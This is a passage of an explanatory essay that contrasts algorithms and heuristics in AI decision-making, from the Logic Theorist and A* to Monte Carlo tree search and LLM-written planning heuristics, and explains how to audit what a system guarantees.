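# Algorithms and heuristics in AI decisions: what each means for prediction, explanation and responsibility

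## What separates an algorithm from a heuristic

An algorithm, in the strict sense, is a procedure proven to produce a correct result for a stated problem. A heuristic is a procedure that may solve the problem but has no such proof. Computers use both to make decisions. A route planner can use an algorithm to find a path that is provably the shortest on its map. A chess program doesn't have time to follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it uses a heuristic: it searches some moves ahead, estimates which side stands better in the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best estimate. An auditor, judge or manager assessing such a system will want to know what it will decide, why it decided as it did, and who is responsible for the outcome. Whether the system runs an algorithm or a heuristic affects all three answers, though less directly than people tend to assume.

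### The definitions of 1957

The distinction in this form dates from the first years of AI research. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon reserved the word "algorithm" for a process that guarantees a solution to a given problem. They called a process a heuristic for a problem if it might solve the problem but was not guaranteed to.

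An algorithm is guaranteed to find a solution, but not to find it quickly. They illustrated this with a combination safe. Trying every setting in turn is an algorithm because it is bound to open the safe eventually. If the lock takes three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million combinations, and at ten seconds a try the work could last 116 days nonstop. With ten numbers, the same algorithm has the same guarantee but could take some thirty trillion years. A burglar who starts with the owner's birthday is using a heuristic, which may open the safe within a minute or not at all.

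Both definitions are relative to a problem, so a procedure can be an algorithm for one problem and a heuristic for another. For example, a cashier might make change by always handing over the largest coin that does not exceed the amount still owed. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, this rule provably uses the fewest coins possible. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the proof does not hold, because the same rule makes 6 from a 4 and two 1s when two 3s would be enough.

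A proof that an algorithm is correct covers only the problem as someone wrote it down. For example, a bank's program may provably find the set of loans with the highest predicted return, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the borrowers will repay.

### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated the difference with a program called the Logic Theorist, or LT, which looked for proofs in the sentential calculus, the part of logic that deals with "not", "or" and "implies". Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived many theorems from a few axioms. A proof here is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that follows from previous lines by fixed rules. One rule, substitution, lets one replace every p in "(p or p) implies p" with "p or q".

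LT worked mostly backwards from the formula it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or stored theorem that substitution would turn into that formula. If it found none, it created subproblems. If the goal was B and memory held the theorem "A implies B", proving A would be enough, so A became a new goal. If the goal was "A implies C" and memory held "A implies B", it was enough to prove "B implies C". LT then applied the same methods to the new goals. It also used a rough test of similarity to the goal to skip stored theorems that looked unpromising. This saved a great deal of work but could exclude a theorem the proof needed.

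For comparison, the three described a procedure that is guaranteed to find a proof of any theorem, which they called the British Museum algorithm. (The name is usually taken as a joke about monkeys at typewriters, who would eventually reproduce every book in the museum.) It starts from the axioms, generates everything that follows from them in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on, checking each new statement against the theorem to be proved. Every theorem has a proof of finite length, so the procedure must eventually reach it. The guarantee does not extend to deciding whether a formula is a theorem, because if it isn't one, the procedure goes on generating statements forever without establishing that.

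In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe running the Logic Theorist (LT) on the JOHNNIAC, a RAND Corporation computer that carried out about 15,000 operations a second. They stored the axioms in memory, then gave LT the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia* in their printed order, adding each theorem to memory once LT had proved it. LT proved 38 of the 52, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. The time rose sharply with each additional step in the proof.

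Theorem 2.31, one of the fourteen that LT failed to prove, states that "p or (q or r)" implies "(p or q) or r". To a human reader, this is hardly more than moving a bracket. LT stopped without finding a proof, and the experimenters could learn very little from that, because a heuristic can fail whether the answer is far off or one step away. The British Museum algorithm would eventually have found a proof.

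The 1958 estimate was that the main exhaustive alternative to LT would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that LT proved in a few minutes. This rough figure applies to one slow algorithm, not to the best possible one. A truth table can confirm 2.31 in eight rows by checking every combination of true and false for its three variables, though this does not by itself derive the theorem from the axioms. The estimate also depends on the hardware. At three billion operations a second, a thousand years of work on the JOHNNIAC would take about two days, but the algorithm's guarantee would be the same.

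Further runs showed how much a heuristic's performance can depend on circumstances. With all the earlier theorems in memory, LT proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, in a single step. With only the axioms in memory, it found no proof. Adding back one earlier theorem, 2.03, let it find a proof, but this took fifteen minutes and three steps. An exhaustive search would have reached a proof from the axioms alone.

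LT might fail to find a proof, but any proof it printed was valid because every line followed by the rules of logic. Many heuristics offer no such guarantee about their results, including those that choose a chess move or compute a credit score.

A procedure can skip possibilities without being a heuristic. Alpha-beta, which searches games, and A*, which finds paths, can both leave most possibilities unexamined and still keep their guarantees under stated conditions.

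### Two senses of "algorithm"

Most people who write about algorithms today use the word more loosely. Andrew Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, a law article that proposes a federal regulator for dangerous software, treats algorithms simply as instructions that a computer can execute. In this sense every program is an algorithm, and Tutt applies the word to web search, chess machines and self-driving cars. Benoît Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, reviewed several published definitions and concluded that no standard, rigorous one exists. One describes an algorithm as a series of steps that somebody undertakes to solve a problem, with no requirement that the steps succeed. Some sources still use the strict sense, including a computing dictionary in Tutt's footnotes that calls an algorithm a recipe for finding "the right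 answer".

In the broad sense, LT is an algorithm. Newell and colleagues built it from completely definite operations, combined by completely definite rules. They point out that the program and the task together determine everything it does, though this did not mean they could predict its behavior in practice. So a heuristic program follows its instructions as strictly as the British Museum algorithm does, and it need not be vague or random. The two differ in what someone has proved about their results. A procedure can therefore move from one category to the other without any change to its code, when someone finds the proof.

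People also make the opposite mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* criticizes how people now use "nonalgorithmic" for computer operations that nobody explicitly planned, such as those of a trained network. These operations are still ordinary computations. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out in 1936 what a computing machine can do in principle, sketched trainable networks in 1948 and meant to run them as programs on a digital computer.

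A claim such as "the decision was made by an algorithm" therefore needs clarifying. The speaker may mean the word broadly, that a computer followed instructions, which is true of every automated decision, or strictly, that somebody has proved something about the answer. Much of the word's reassurance comes from the strict sense, though people now often use it in the broad one. "Program" or "procedure" would convey the broad sense without the ambiguity.

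### Why heuristics resemble intuition

People compare heuristics to intuition because both reach an answer without going through all the alternatives. An experienced doctor does not consider every disease in the textbook. LT was selective in a similar way, and Newell and colleagues argued that its success came from processes like those people use rather than from the computer's speed. As evidence they cited its sensitivity to hints and to the order of the problems, effects they said were easy to reproduce with human subjects. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison was qualitative, they had not yet given LT's problems to people, and they had written the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to human data.

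Simon's later account of intuition as recognition makes the resemblance more exact. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. We recognise a friend's face in the same way, at once and without being able to list the features we relied on. A chess master playing many weaker opponents at the same time hardly calculates. The master sees a familiar weakness and moves, and still plays only a little below tournament standard. Simon thought a computer could do this with rules of the form "if this pattern is present, take that action". He added that people choosing in real life seldom find the best option and instead stop at one that is good enough, which he called "satisficing".

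On this account intuition is fast, draws on experience and can be wrong, and heuristics share all three features. Human experts also cannot describe how their intuition reached an answer, but LT did not have this limitation. Its programmers could have it print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, including the failures, in as much detail as they liked. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, argued more generally that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can look inside them.

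They were speaking of programs that people had written. A neural network acquires its heuristics in training, and nobody writes them down. Anyone can still inspect the network, but they will find a very large set of numbers rather than a list of rules. Such a network is closer than LT to Simon's picture of the expert who recognises without being able to explain.

### Turing on machines that are never wrong

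Ten years before the 1957 definitions, Turing had already argued that insisting on a guarantee can rule out intelligence. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, reprinted in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

Turing was answering the objection that human mathematicians have something no machine can have. Mathematicians had shown that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. A machine built for the task that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to succeed eventually. Turing replied that this was unfair to the machine, because mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and we let them try again.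 The theorems apply only to machines that make no mistakes, so they leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if we allow it occasional wrong answers too.

Turing meant that anyone who insists on never being wrong must leave some questions unanswered. He was not praising error. He had accepted a similar trade-off in chess the year before, when he wrote that a machine could probably learn to play very well, at the risk of an occasional serious mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects that passage with the 1947 lecture. He still wanted proof for numerical work. In the lecture he observed that human calculators can use common sense to tell roughly how accurate their answers are, but a digital computer cannot, so its error bounds must rest on proved inequalities.

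Turing and the team behind LT, Newell, Shaw and Simon, gave up the guarantee for different reasons. For Turing's problem, mathematics rules out a machine that always answers and is always right. Exhaustive search would have proved every one of LT's theorems, but it would have taken too long. The reason matters for any heuristic, because a faster computer or a better method may one day restore a guarantee that was given up only to save time.

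### Prediction, explanation and responsibility

Tutt defines a program's predictability as a measure of how difficult its outputs are to predict, and its explainability as a measure of how difficult they are to explain. Both properties are therefore matters of degree, and the difficulty depends on who is trying and with what tools. The definitions are usable but rather bare, since they don't specify whether one wants to predict the exact output or some fact about it, such as that no shorter route exists.

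Predictability and explainability can vary independently, which Tutt illustrates with medicines. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered the use that made the drug famous. Such effects are very hard to predict, but once they appear, researchers can sometimes, but not always, explain them easily.

Engineers sometimes cannot explain a software error even after it happens. In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the category "U.S. Cities" it answered "Toronto" to a clue about a city's airports. Both humans wrote "Chicago". IBM's engineers pointed out that Watson gave little weight to category titles, that some U.S. towns are called Toronto, and that the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League. Any or all of these might have caused the error, but the engineers did not really know, and they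 had no ready way to prevent a repeat.

Responsibility concerns who must answer for a decision, correct it, and pay if it does harm. Tutt expects several difficulties in assigning it. Lawyers have a workable idea of what makes a person negligent, but no comparable idea for a program. Causes are also hard to trace. If a hiring program appears to discriminate, the source may be a programmer's typing error, the training data, wider social prejudice reflected in that data, or an unlikely run of cases that involved no discrimination. And the work is often divided, with one company selling the code, another selling the data, and a human employee confirming each decision.

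Many people believe that algorithms are predictable and explainable, so somebody can answer for them, while heuristics are neither and leave nobody clearly responsible. Tutt takes a similar view. He says the programmer of an ordinary program anticipated its outputs and can go back through the instructions to find an error, whereas machine-learning programs are unpredictable "almost by definition".

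But Tutt distinguishes programs that people write from programs that they train, which is different from distinguishing algorithms from heuristics. His proposed scale of complexity runs from the "white box", a program that is entirely deterministic, to the "black box", whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. The scale does not consider whether a program is guaranteed to find a solution. LT would count as a white box because it is a fixed set of instructions. So, more or less, would Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue usually searched six to eight moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by more than eight thousand features, most of which its makers had chosen and weighted by hand. It was not guaranteed to find the best move, yet Tutt presents it as conceptually simple. The British Museum algorithm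 is guaranteed to find a proof eventually, but nobody could have predicted which proof of theorem 2.31 it would print, or when, without running it.

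## Working out what a system guarantees

When a vendor calls a decision system "guaranteed optimal", the claim usually rests on a proof about one part of the system. An assessor can find out which part by examining each one separately. Most systems that search for an answer have four parts. The specification states what counts as a correct or best answer. The model describes the part of the world that the decision concerns. The search generates candidate answers and compares them, and the evaluation function estimates how good an unfinished candidate is. In a route planner, the specification might be "least driving time", the model is the map with a time for each road, the search extends routes from the starting point, and the evaluation function estimates how far each partial route still has to go.

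The assessor then checks what proofs exist for each part and what conditions they assume. Often only the search has a proof. Nobody can prove that a map matches the roads, or that the driver wants the fastest route rather than the safest. Some systems lack one of the parts. A credit score, for example, is little more than an evaluation function with a cut-off, so it has no search to prove anything about.

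### Six kinds of guarantee

"Guaranteed" can mean at least six things, and a system may have any one of them without the others.

| Guarantee | What it promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is correct (soundness) | Any answer the procedure gives meets the specification | The Logic Theorist, whose printed proofs were all valid |
| It always finds an answer (completeness) | If an answer exists, the procedure eventually gives one | The British Museum algorithm |
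| The answer is the best (optimality) | No other candidate scores better | The largest-coin rule with American coins |
| The answer is within a stated factor of the best | The cost is at most, say, twice the lowest possible | Weighted A*, described below |
| The error probability has a limit | The answer is wrong with at most a stated probability | Randomised tests for prime numbers |
| The run ends in a stated time | The procedure stops after at most a known number of steps | Trying all million settings of a safe |

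Soundness and completeness are easy to confuse. A sound program gives no wrong answers, so a program that never answers is sound. A program that replies "theorem" to every formula is complete, because it misses no theorem, but it is useless. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a paper on planning programs written by language models, has separate theorems for the two properties. (PDDL is the standard language for stating planning problems.) In one of its approaches, the AI-written program chooses each action directly. Any plan this produces is valid, but it may produce none. In another, the AI-written program only estimates how promising each state is, and a conventional search does the rest. This approach is sound, and it is also complete if the number of states is finite and no estimate is infinite. An infinite estimate makes the search discard a state as hopeless, so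 a mistaken one could remove the only way to the goal.

An assessor who is given a limit on error probability should ask where the probability comes from. The Miller–Rabin test decides whether a number is prime by running trials with randomly chosen numbers. A number that is not prime passes each trial with a probability of at most one in four, so it passes twenty trials with a probability below one in a trillion. This probability comes from the program's own random choices, so the limit holds whatever number is entered. A trained system's stated error rate is usually an average over cases like those in some sample, and it guarantees nothing about an unusual case.

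### A game tree worked by hand

A game small enough to work out on paper shows the difference between skipping possibilities by proof and skipping them by estimate. A program chooses move A, B or C, the opponent chooses one of three replies to that move, and the game ends with a score. A higher score is better for the program and worse for the opponent.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Worst case |
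|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 7, 9 | 2 |
| C | 9, 4, 6 | 4 |

Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. It therefore scores each move by its worst outcome and picks the move with the highest score. Here it picks C, which guarantees the program a score of at least 4 whatever the opponent does.

Minimax examines all nine final positions, or leaves, while alpha-beta reaches the same decision after examining seven. Alpha-beta first looks at all three replies to A and finds that choosing A guarantees a score of 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less whatever the remaining replies score, and alpha-beta skips them. It must look at all three replies to C, because any of them might have scored below 3. This pruning is sound because the program skips only positions that provably can't affect the decision.

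The order in which alpha-beta examines the moves affects how many leaves it has to check but not the result. It needs only five leaves if it starts with C, because the first reply to A and the first reply to B each rule out the move. It needs all nine if it takes B, then A, then C. Chess programs therefore use heuristics to decide the order, for example by trying captures first. With 36 moves in every position, a search four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, has about 1.7 million leaves. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering examines 2,591 of them. A bad ordering heuristic slows the search, but it can't make the program choose a worse move from a completed search.

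Forward pruning skips a move because an estimate makes it look unpromising. If a quick first look rates C poorly, the program drops it, compares A with B, and plays A, which is worth 3, one point less than C. The program can't discover this loss during the run because it never examines the replies to C. In *An Analysis of Forward Pruning*, Smith and Nau (1994) likewise say that alpha-beta ignores positions that it can prove irrelevant, while forward pruning ignores positions that merely seem irrelevant. They add that some version of forward pruning seems to be "what people do".

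Forward pruning doesn't necessarily make a program play worse, because dropping a third of the moves at every turn lets it look further ahead in the same time. Smith and Nau compared a full search with one that kept only two of every three moves, using sets of 5,000 random game trees. For the same number of positions generated, forward pruning generally chose better where neighbouring moves tended to have similar values, because a wrongly dropped move usually leaves another that is nearly as good. It chose slightly worse where the values were independent. Smith and Nau reported that chess programs had largely given up the technique, but *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006) describes it as common again by 2006.

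Lim and Lee also proved that the errors forward pruning can cause depend on whose moves the program drops. In the small game, a program that wrongly drops its own move C loses one point, because it falls back on its second-best move. If it instead drops the opponent's reply that holds B to 2, B appears to be worth 7, and the program plays it although it is the worst of the three moves. Dropping one's own moves can only make a position look worse than it is, so a move the program has evaluated correctly never falls in the ranking. Dropping the opponent's replies can only make a position look better, so the worst move can be ranked first. In a million random trees for each setting, with five moves in every position, programs that pruned only their own moves almost never chose the worst or second-worst move, while programs that pruned only the opponent's replies did so much more often. A heuristic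 whose answers are not guaranteed can therefore still have proved properties from which an assessor can tell which mistakes to look for.

A chess program has to stop searching before the end of the game, so it uses the evaluation function's estimates in place of final scores. The proof for alpha-beta still holds, but it now guarantees only that the program plays the move minimax would have played with the same estimates at the same depth. If the reply to C that the program rates at 4 is really a lost position, worth 0, alpha-beta will still choose C without any error in the search.

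### A* and estimates that never overestimate

An estimate does not always weaken the result in this way. The best-known exception is A* (pronounced "A star"), which finds the shortest path through a network. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael presented it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968) as a way to use knowledge of the problem to save work, as heuristics do, while still guaranteeing the shortest path.

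A* gives each place n it has reached a number, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. At each step, A* picks the place with the lowest f and extends the path from there. It stops when the place it picks is the goal.

On a map, two routes lead from a start S to a goal G, one through A and one through B. The road from S to A has length 1 and the road from A to G has length 3, for a total of 4. The road from S to B has length 2 and the road from B to G has length 3, for a total of 5. The estimated distances to G are h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 3. After leaving S, A* has f(A) = 1 + 2 = 3 and f(B) = 2 + 3 = 5. It extends A and reaches G at a distance of 4. Since 4 is less than f(B), it takes G next and returns the route through A without exploring beyond B.

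If h(A) is raised to 6, f(A) becomes 7. A* then extends B first, reaches G at a cost of 5, and stops because 5 is less than 7. The route through A has a cost of only 4, since the true remaining cost from A is 3, but A* never tries it because the estimate of 6 is too high.

Hart and colleagues proved that this can't happen if h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose A* is about to return a route that costs more than C*, the cost of the lowest-cost route. Until A* finishes, it has always reached some place n on the lowest-cost route by the lowest-cost path but not yet extended it. There g(n) is exact and h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost, so f(n) is at most C*. The goal, reached by the worse route, has an f above C*. A* always takes the lowest f, so it would have taken n first. The proof also needs every road to cost at least some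 fixed positive amount, or the search could go on forever along steps of ever lower cost.

The theorem holds even if h is zero everywhere, since that estimate is admissible, but A* then spreads out from the start without favouring the direction of the goal. For road distances, Hart and colleagues suggested using the airline distance to the goal, because no road can be shorter. An assessor should check that this reasoning fits the costs in use. If the planner minimises driving time, dividing the airline distance by the highest speed possible on any road gives an admissible estimate. Dividing by the average speed instead can overestimate the time, because a motorway may be faster than average. A programmer could easily make this change without noticing that it removes the guarantee.

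An overestimate does not always cause an error. With h(A) = 3.5, which is half a unit too high, f(A) is 4.5 and A* still finds the cheaper route, though it is no longer guaranteed to. Tests on a handful of maps might well miss the problem.

### Answers within a stated factor of the best

Many users would accept a slightly worse route in exchange for a faster search. Weighted A* does this by multiplying the estimate by a weight w of at least 1, so that f(n) = g(n) + w × h(n). The larger the weight, the more the search favours places that seem close to the goal. If h is admissible, the route costs at most w times as much as the cheapest one. The proof is nearly the same as before. For the place n on the cheapest route, g(n) + w × h(n) is at most w × (g(n) + h(n)), which is at most w × C*, so Weighted A* would take n before any goal that costs more than w × C*. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal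 Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) extends the argument to a search that starts from both ends at once.

This bound also applies to the run that went wrong above. Its estimates were 6 for A and 3 for B. Halving them gives 3 and 1.5, neither an overestimate, and a weight of 2 restores the original values. The run was therefore weighted A* with w = 2, so its result, which cost 5, could not have cost more than 8. An assessor who finds that an estimate is sometimes too high should therefore ask by how much. If it is never more than 20% above the true remaining cost, the answer costs at most 20% more than the best one.

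*Focal search* completely separates the guarantee from the guidance. As *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) describes it, the procedure uses an admissible estimate to find the lowest f among the places not yet extended, which can't exceed the cost of the best route. A second rule then chooses among the places whose f is at most w times that number. This rule can be anything, including an estimate that is often wrong. The goal must also be within the limit when the procedure takes it, so the route costs at most w times the best.

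None of these searches has a useful limit on its running time. An approximation algorithm, in the usual sense, has both such a limit and a proven bound on the ratio between its answer and the best one. Suppose a building's owner wants a camera at one or both ends of every corridor, and wants to buy as few cameras as possible. No known fast method always finds the minimum. A simple alternative is to find a corridor with no camera at either end, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has a camera. The corridors picked this way never share a junction, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them. The procedure uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum. It also finishes after at most one round per corridor.

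The ratio of 2 holds for every building, but it can be useless for a particular one. If a building has 100 junctions and needs at least 60 cameras, the guarantee only limits the answer to 120 cameras, even though putting one at every junction would take just 100. The answer may be much better than the guarantee, as with the route that came to 5 when the limit was 8, but only a test on real cases can show that.

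### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo and its successors, the Google DeepMind programs that mastered Go and chess, use Monte Carlo tree search, whose guarantee is weaker than any of these. The search runs many simulated games from the current position. In each game, it chooses moves by how well they have done so far, plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, so it never abandons a move for good. Its estimate of each move should improve as it runs more simulations.

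For more than ten years, the theoretical support for Monte Carlo tree search was a convergence proof that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the proof was incomplete, because one step needed certain random quantities to be independent, and they are not. The paper changed the formula for the exploration bonus and proved that the corrected version converges in problems with a single decision-maker. The remaining error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many simulations. The other comes from the estimates at the edge of the search tree. A deeper tree reduces it, but more simulations in the same tree do not.

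This guarantee describes what happens as the number of simulations grows without limit, but a program that has to move within a minute stops long before that. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls the rate of convergence dispiritingly slow and shows that a simpler strategy has a faster one in theory. Chang concludes that the standard form of the search still has no theoretical support except as a heuristic.

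A kind of search that has been proven to find the best move eventually can still take impractically long on some problems. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed a chain of D decisions. At each one, the program can leave and collect a reward or continue without one. Leaving at once gives almost the maximum reward, leaving later gives less and less, and only reaching the end of the chain gives the full amount. The search keeps returning to the early exits because they have given high rewards. The number of simulations needed to first reach the end grows at least doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2^D, whereas examining the whole tree takes only about 2^D steps. The result covers AlphaZero's way of choosing moves, if its network gives the two options equal probability. It also covers a search whose bonus has the same form,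 up to constants, as the one that Shah and colleagues proved convergent.

Real games are seldom built like this chain, and programs of this type play Go and chess better than any human. But people know this from measuring how well the programs play. No theorem gives the quality of a move after, say, a thousand simulations, so for an audit, Monte Carlo tree search with a time limit is a heuristic.

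### Evaluation functions that come from training

Estimates from a neural network are usually not covered by any proof. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in "Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*", tried to get as close as possible to such a proof for Rubik's Cube. The conventional estimate for the cube comes from a table that stores the exact number of moves needed to solve each position of a simplified puzzle, for example one that ignores everything except the eight corner pieces. Solving only the corners never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so the estimate is admissible. The corner table has about 88 million entries and takes up 44 megabytes.

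Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to reproduce four such tables in much less space, using a training penalty aimed at overestimates. The corner network takes up less than two megabytes and overestimates in about 3 of every 10 million positions, or roughly 26 in the whole table. The worst of the four networks overestimates in about 9 of every 100,000. With ordinary training, the rates were between 0.2% and 15%. Futuhi and Sturtevant also compressed the tables the traditional way, by grouping entries and keeping only the smallest in each group. This method never overestimates, but its estimates are weaker, averaging 6.84 moves on the corner table compared with 8.76 for the network.

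With even 26 overestimates, A* is no longer guaranteed to return the shortest solution. Futuhi and Sturtevant proved that the excess cost of its answer is at most the largest overestimate on the best path. On the four-place map, where h(A) was too high by 3, this limits the cost to 7, compared with 8 under the weighted bound. For the Rubik's Cube networks, a programmer can recover the guarantee by comparing the network with every entry in the full table and storing corrections for the few estimates that are too high. Most networks can't be corrected this way because no such table exists, as with chess positions in general or loan applicants, whose true values nobody has tabulated.

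The same paper gives statistical guarantees. With high probability over the choice of training problems, the average overestimate on new problems is close to the average on the training problems, as long as both come from the same source. An assessor can use this to predict the average overestimate over thousands of decisions. The guarantee doesn't rule out a bad answer in any one decision, and it no longer holds if new problems come from a different source.

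### A heuristic inside an algorithm

Alpha-beta with a move-ordering rule, focal search and A* all contain heuristics and keep their guarantees. A heuristic that only decides what to examine first doesn't weaken a guarantee, however unreliable it is. But when a heuristic decides what to discard or when to stop, its errors can affect the answer unless someone has proved that they are harmless.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal in planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering passengers by lift. They used these functions in a greedy search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate and ignores the cost so far. Language models that write plans directly often produce invalid ones, but every plan from this search was valid because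 it applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal. The search did not guarantee that the plans were short. The best set of functions solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 for a standard hand-designed estimate in the same planner.

The following year, *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) obtained the stronger guarantee. A language model wrote each estimate together with a proof that it never overestimates, and a small program checked the proof. For a lift that can travel between any two floors in one move, one estimate is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number aboard, and F is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. Each waiting passenger must get in and get out, each passenger aboard must get out, and each required floor takes at least one move. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting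 on floor 3 to go to floor 5, and another is aboard and also going to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the shortest plan also takes five actions.

The proof establishes two facts: the estimate is zero when everyone has arrived, and no single action lowers it by more than 1. If the estimate starts at 5, any plan therefore needs at least five actions, so the proof does not have to check each plan separately. It covers buildings of any size, including those much larger than the examples the language model worked with. With such estimates, A* is guaranteed to return the shortest plan, even though a language model wrote them.

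This guarantee does not cover finding a plan in time. With 300 seconds for each problem, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170, while a leading conventional planner solved 272. LeanPlan ran out of time or memory on most of the rest. Someone who hears that the system is "proved optimal" might not expect it to give no answer in seven cases out of ten.

The guarantee also does not cover every part of the system. Pereira and colleagues say their proofs do not check the proof-checking program, the compiler and other software that run the planner, the component that reads in the problem, or the formal definitions of what a planning problem means. An error in any of these could produce a wrong plan despite a correct proof about the estimate. The software is fairly small and heavily used, and an expert can read the definitions, so the remaining risk may be modest. By contrast, the unproved part of a chess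 program that combines alpha-beta with a neural network is the network, which evaluates every position.

### When the proof is right and the answer is wrong

Correct software can still rely on a wrong model or specification. On the four-place map, suppose roadworks raise the cost from A to G from 3 to 6 and nobody updates the map. A* still returns the route through A and reports a cost of 4. The real cost is 7, and the route through B would have cost 5. Rerunning the search or rechecking the proof will not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the map.

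LeanPlan came across a real case in Floortile, a planning problem in which robots move over a grid and paint its tiles. One of the training problems, from a 2023 international planning competition, described the same tile as both occupied by a robot and clear, so a second robot could move onto it. A planner with a perfect proof could have used that move in its shortest plan. Pereira and colleagues found the error because their proofs relied on explicit assumptions about each problem, which the system checks before it starts to search. The system does not apply an estimate to a problem that fails the check, which happened in three of the 1,170 test problems. Checks like these can find a model that contradicts itself or breaks a stated rule, but they would miss a consistent map that is out of date.

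A specification can also be wrong in a way that is harder to notice, when it is reasonable but measures something other than what the user cares about. *Scalable Algorithms with Provable Optimality Bounds for the Multiple Watchman Route Problem* (2026) plans routes for several agents that must together see every part of an area. It judges a plan by its longest route, which suits an owner who wants the job finished quickly. By this measure, a plan in which two robots travel 50 metres each is better than one in which they travel 51 and 5. An owner who pays for electricity by the metre would prefer the second plan, because its total is 56 metres instead of 100. The proved bound applies only to the longest route, so it doesn't guarantee that owner a low total distance.

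If we know how accurate a model is, we can sometimes extend a guarantee about the model to the world. For example, if the true time on every road is within 10% of the time on the map, the route that is fastest on the map takes at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times as long as the truly fastest route. Someone has to keep measuring the roads to support this claim, and a single closed road invalidates it.

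An assessor can record the result of the audit as one conditional sentence, with an "if" for each part that has no proof. For the route planner, it might be "If the map's times are right, if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining time, and if the driver wants the fastest route, then no other route is better." For a chess program, it would be "If the estimates at the edge of the search are right, then no other move has a better worst case." A person can check the route planner's conditions with a stopwatch, a speed limit and a question to the driver, but the chess program's condition is almost as hard to verify as the best move itself.

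## Predicting what a system will decide

A guarantee that no other route is better than the one a system chooses is a prediction. It covers trips that nobody has planned yet, but it doesn't specify which streets the system will choose. People who ask whether a system is predictable may want to know any of four things, and the same system can be easy to predict in one respect and almost impossible to predict in another.

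| What to predict | Example for a route planner | Usual way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The exact decision | Which streets will it choose? | Run the program, or a copy of it, on the same input |
| A property of the decision | Will any other route be shorter? | Prove it |
| How good the decision will be | How often will the driver arrive on time? | Test a sample of cases |
| How long the decision will take | Will the answer arrive within a second? | Prove a limit on the number of steps, or time a sample of runs |

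A heuristic's exact decision is often easier to predict than an algorithm's. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the cashier's largest-coin rule is a heuristic, and anyone can work out that it will pay 6 as 4, 1 and 1. Predicting that a program that always uses the fewest coins will pay 3 and 3 requires comparing the possible combinations. Many rules that decide about people are as simple as the cashier's. If a lender rejects every score below 600, applicants who know their score can predict the decision, even though the lender has no proof that the rule picks out the people who will repay.

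A guarantee that an algorithm is correct is enough to predict its exact decision only if the specification allows a single correct answer. Every correct program for recognising prime numbers will reject 91, because 91 is 7 × 13, so a person can predict the decision without knowing which program will run. But they have to work out independently that 91 is not prime.

### Running the program to find out

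In 1958 Newell and colleagues admitted that writing the Logic Theorist and knowing exactly what was in its memory at the start did little to help them predict what it would do. Detailed prediction was possible in principle, they wrote, but the program was so complex that the only way was to simulate it by hand. Their computer carried out about 900,000 operations a minute. At one operation a second, a person would need more than ten days without a break to predict a proof that took the machine one minute.

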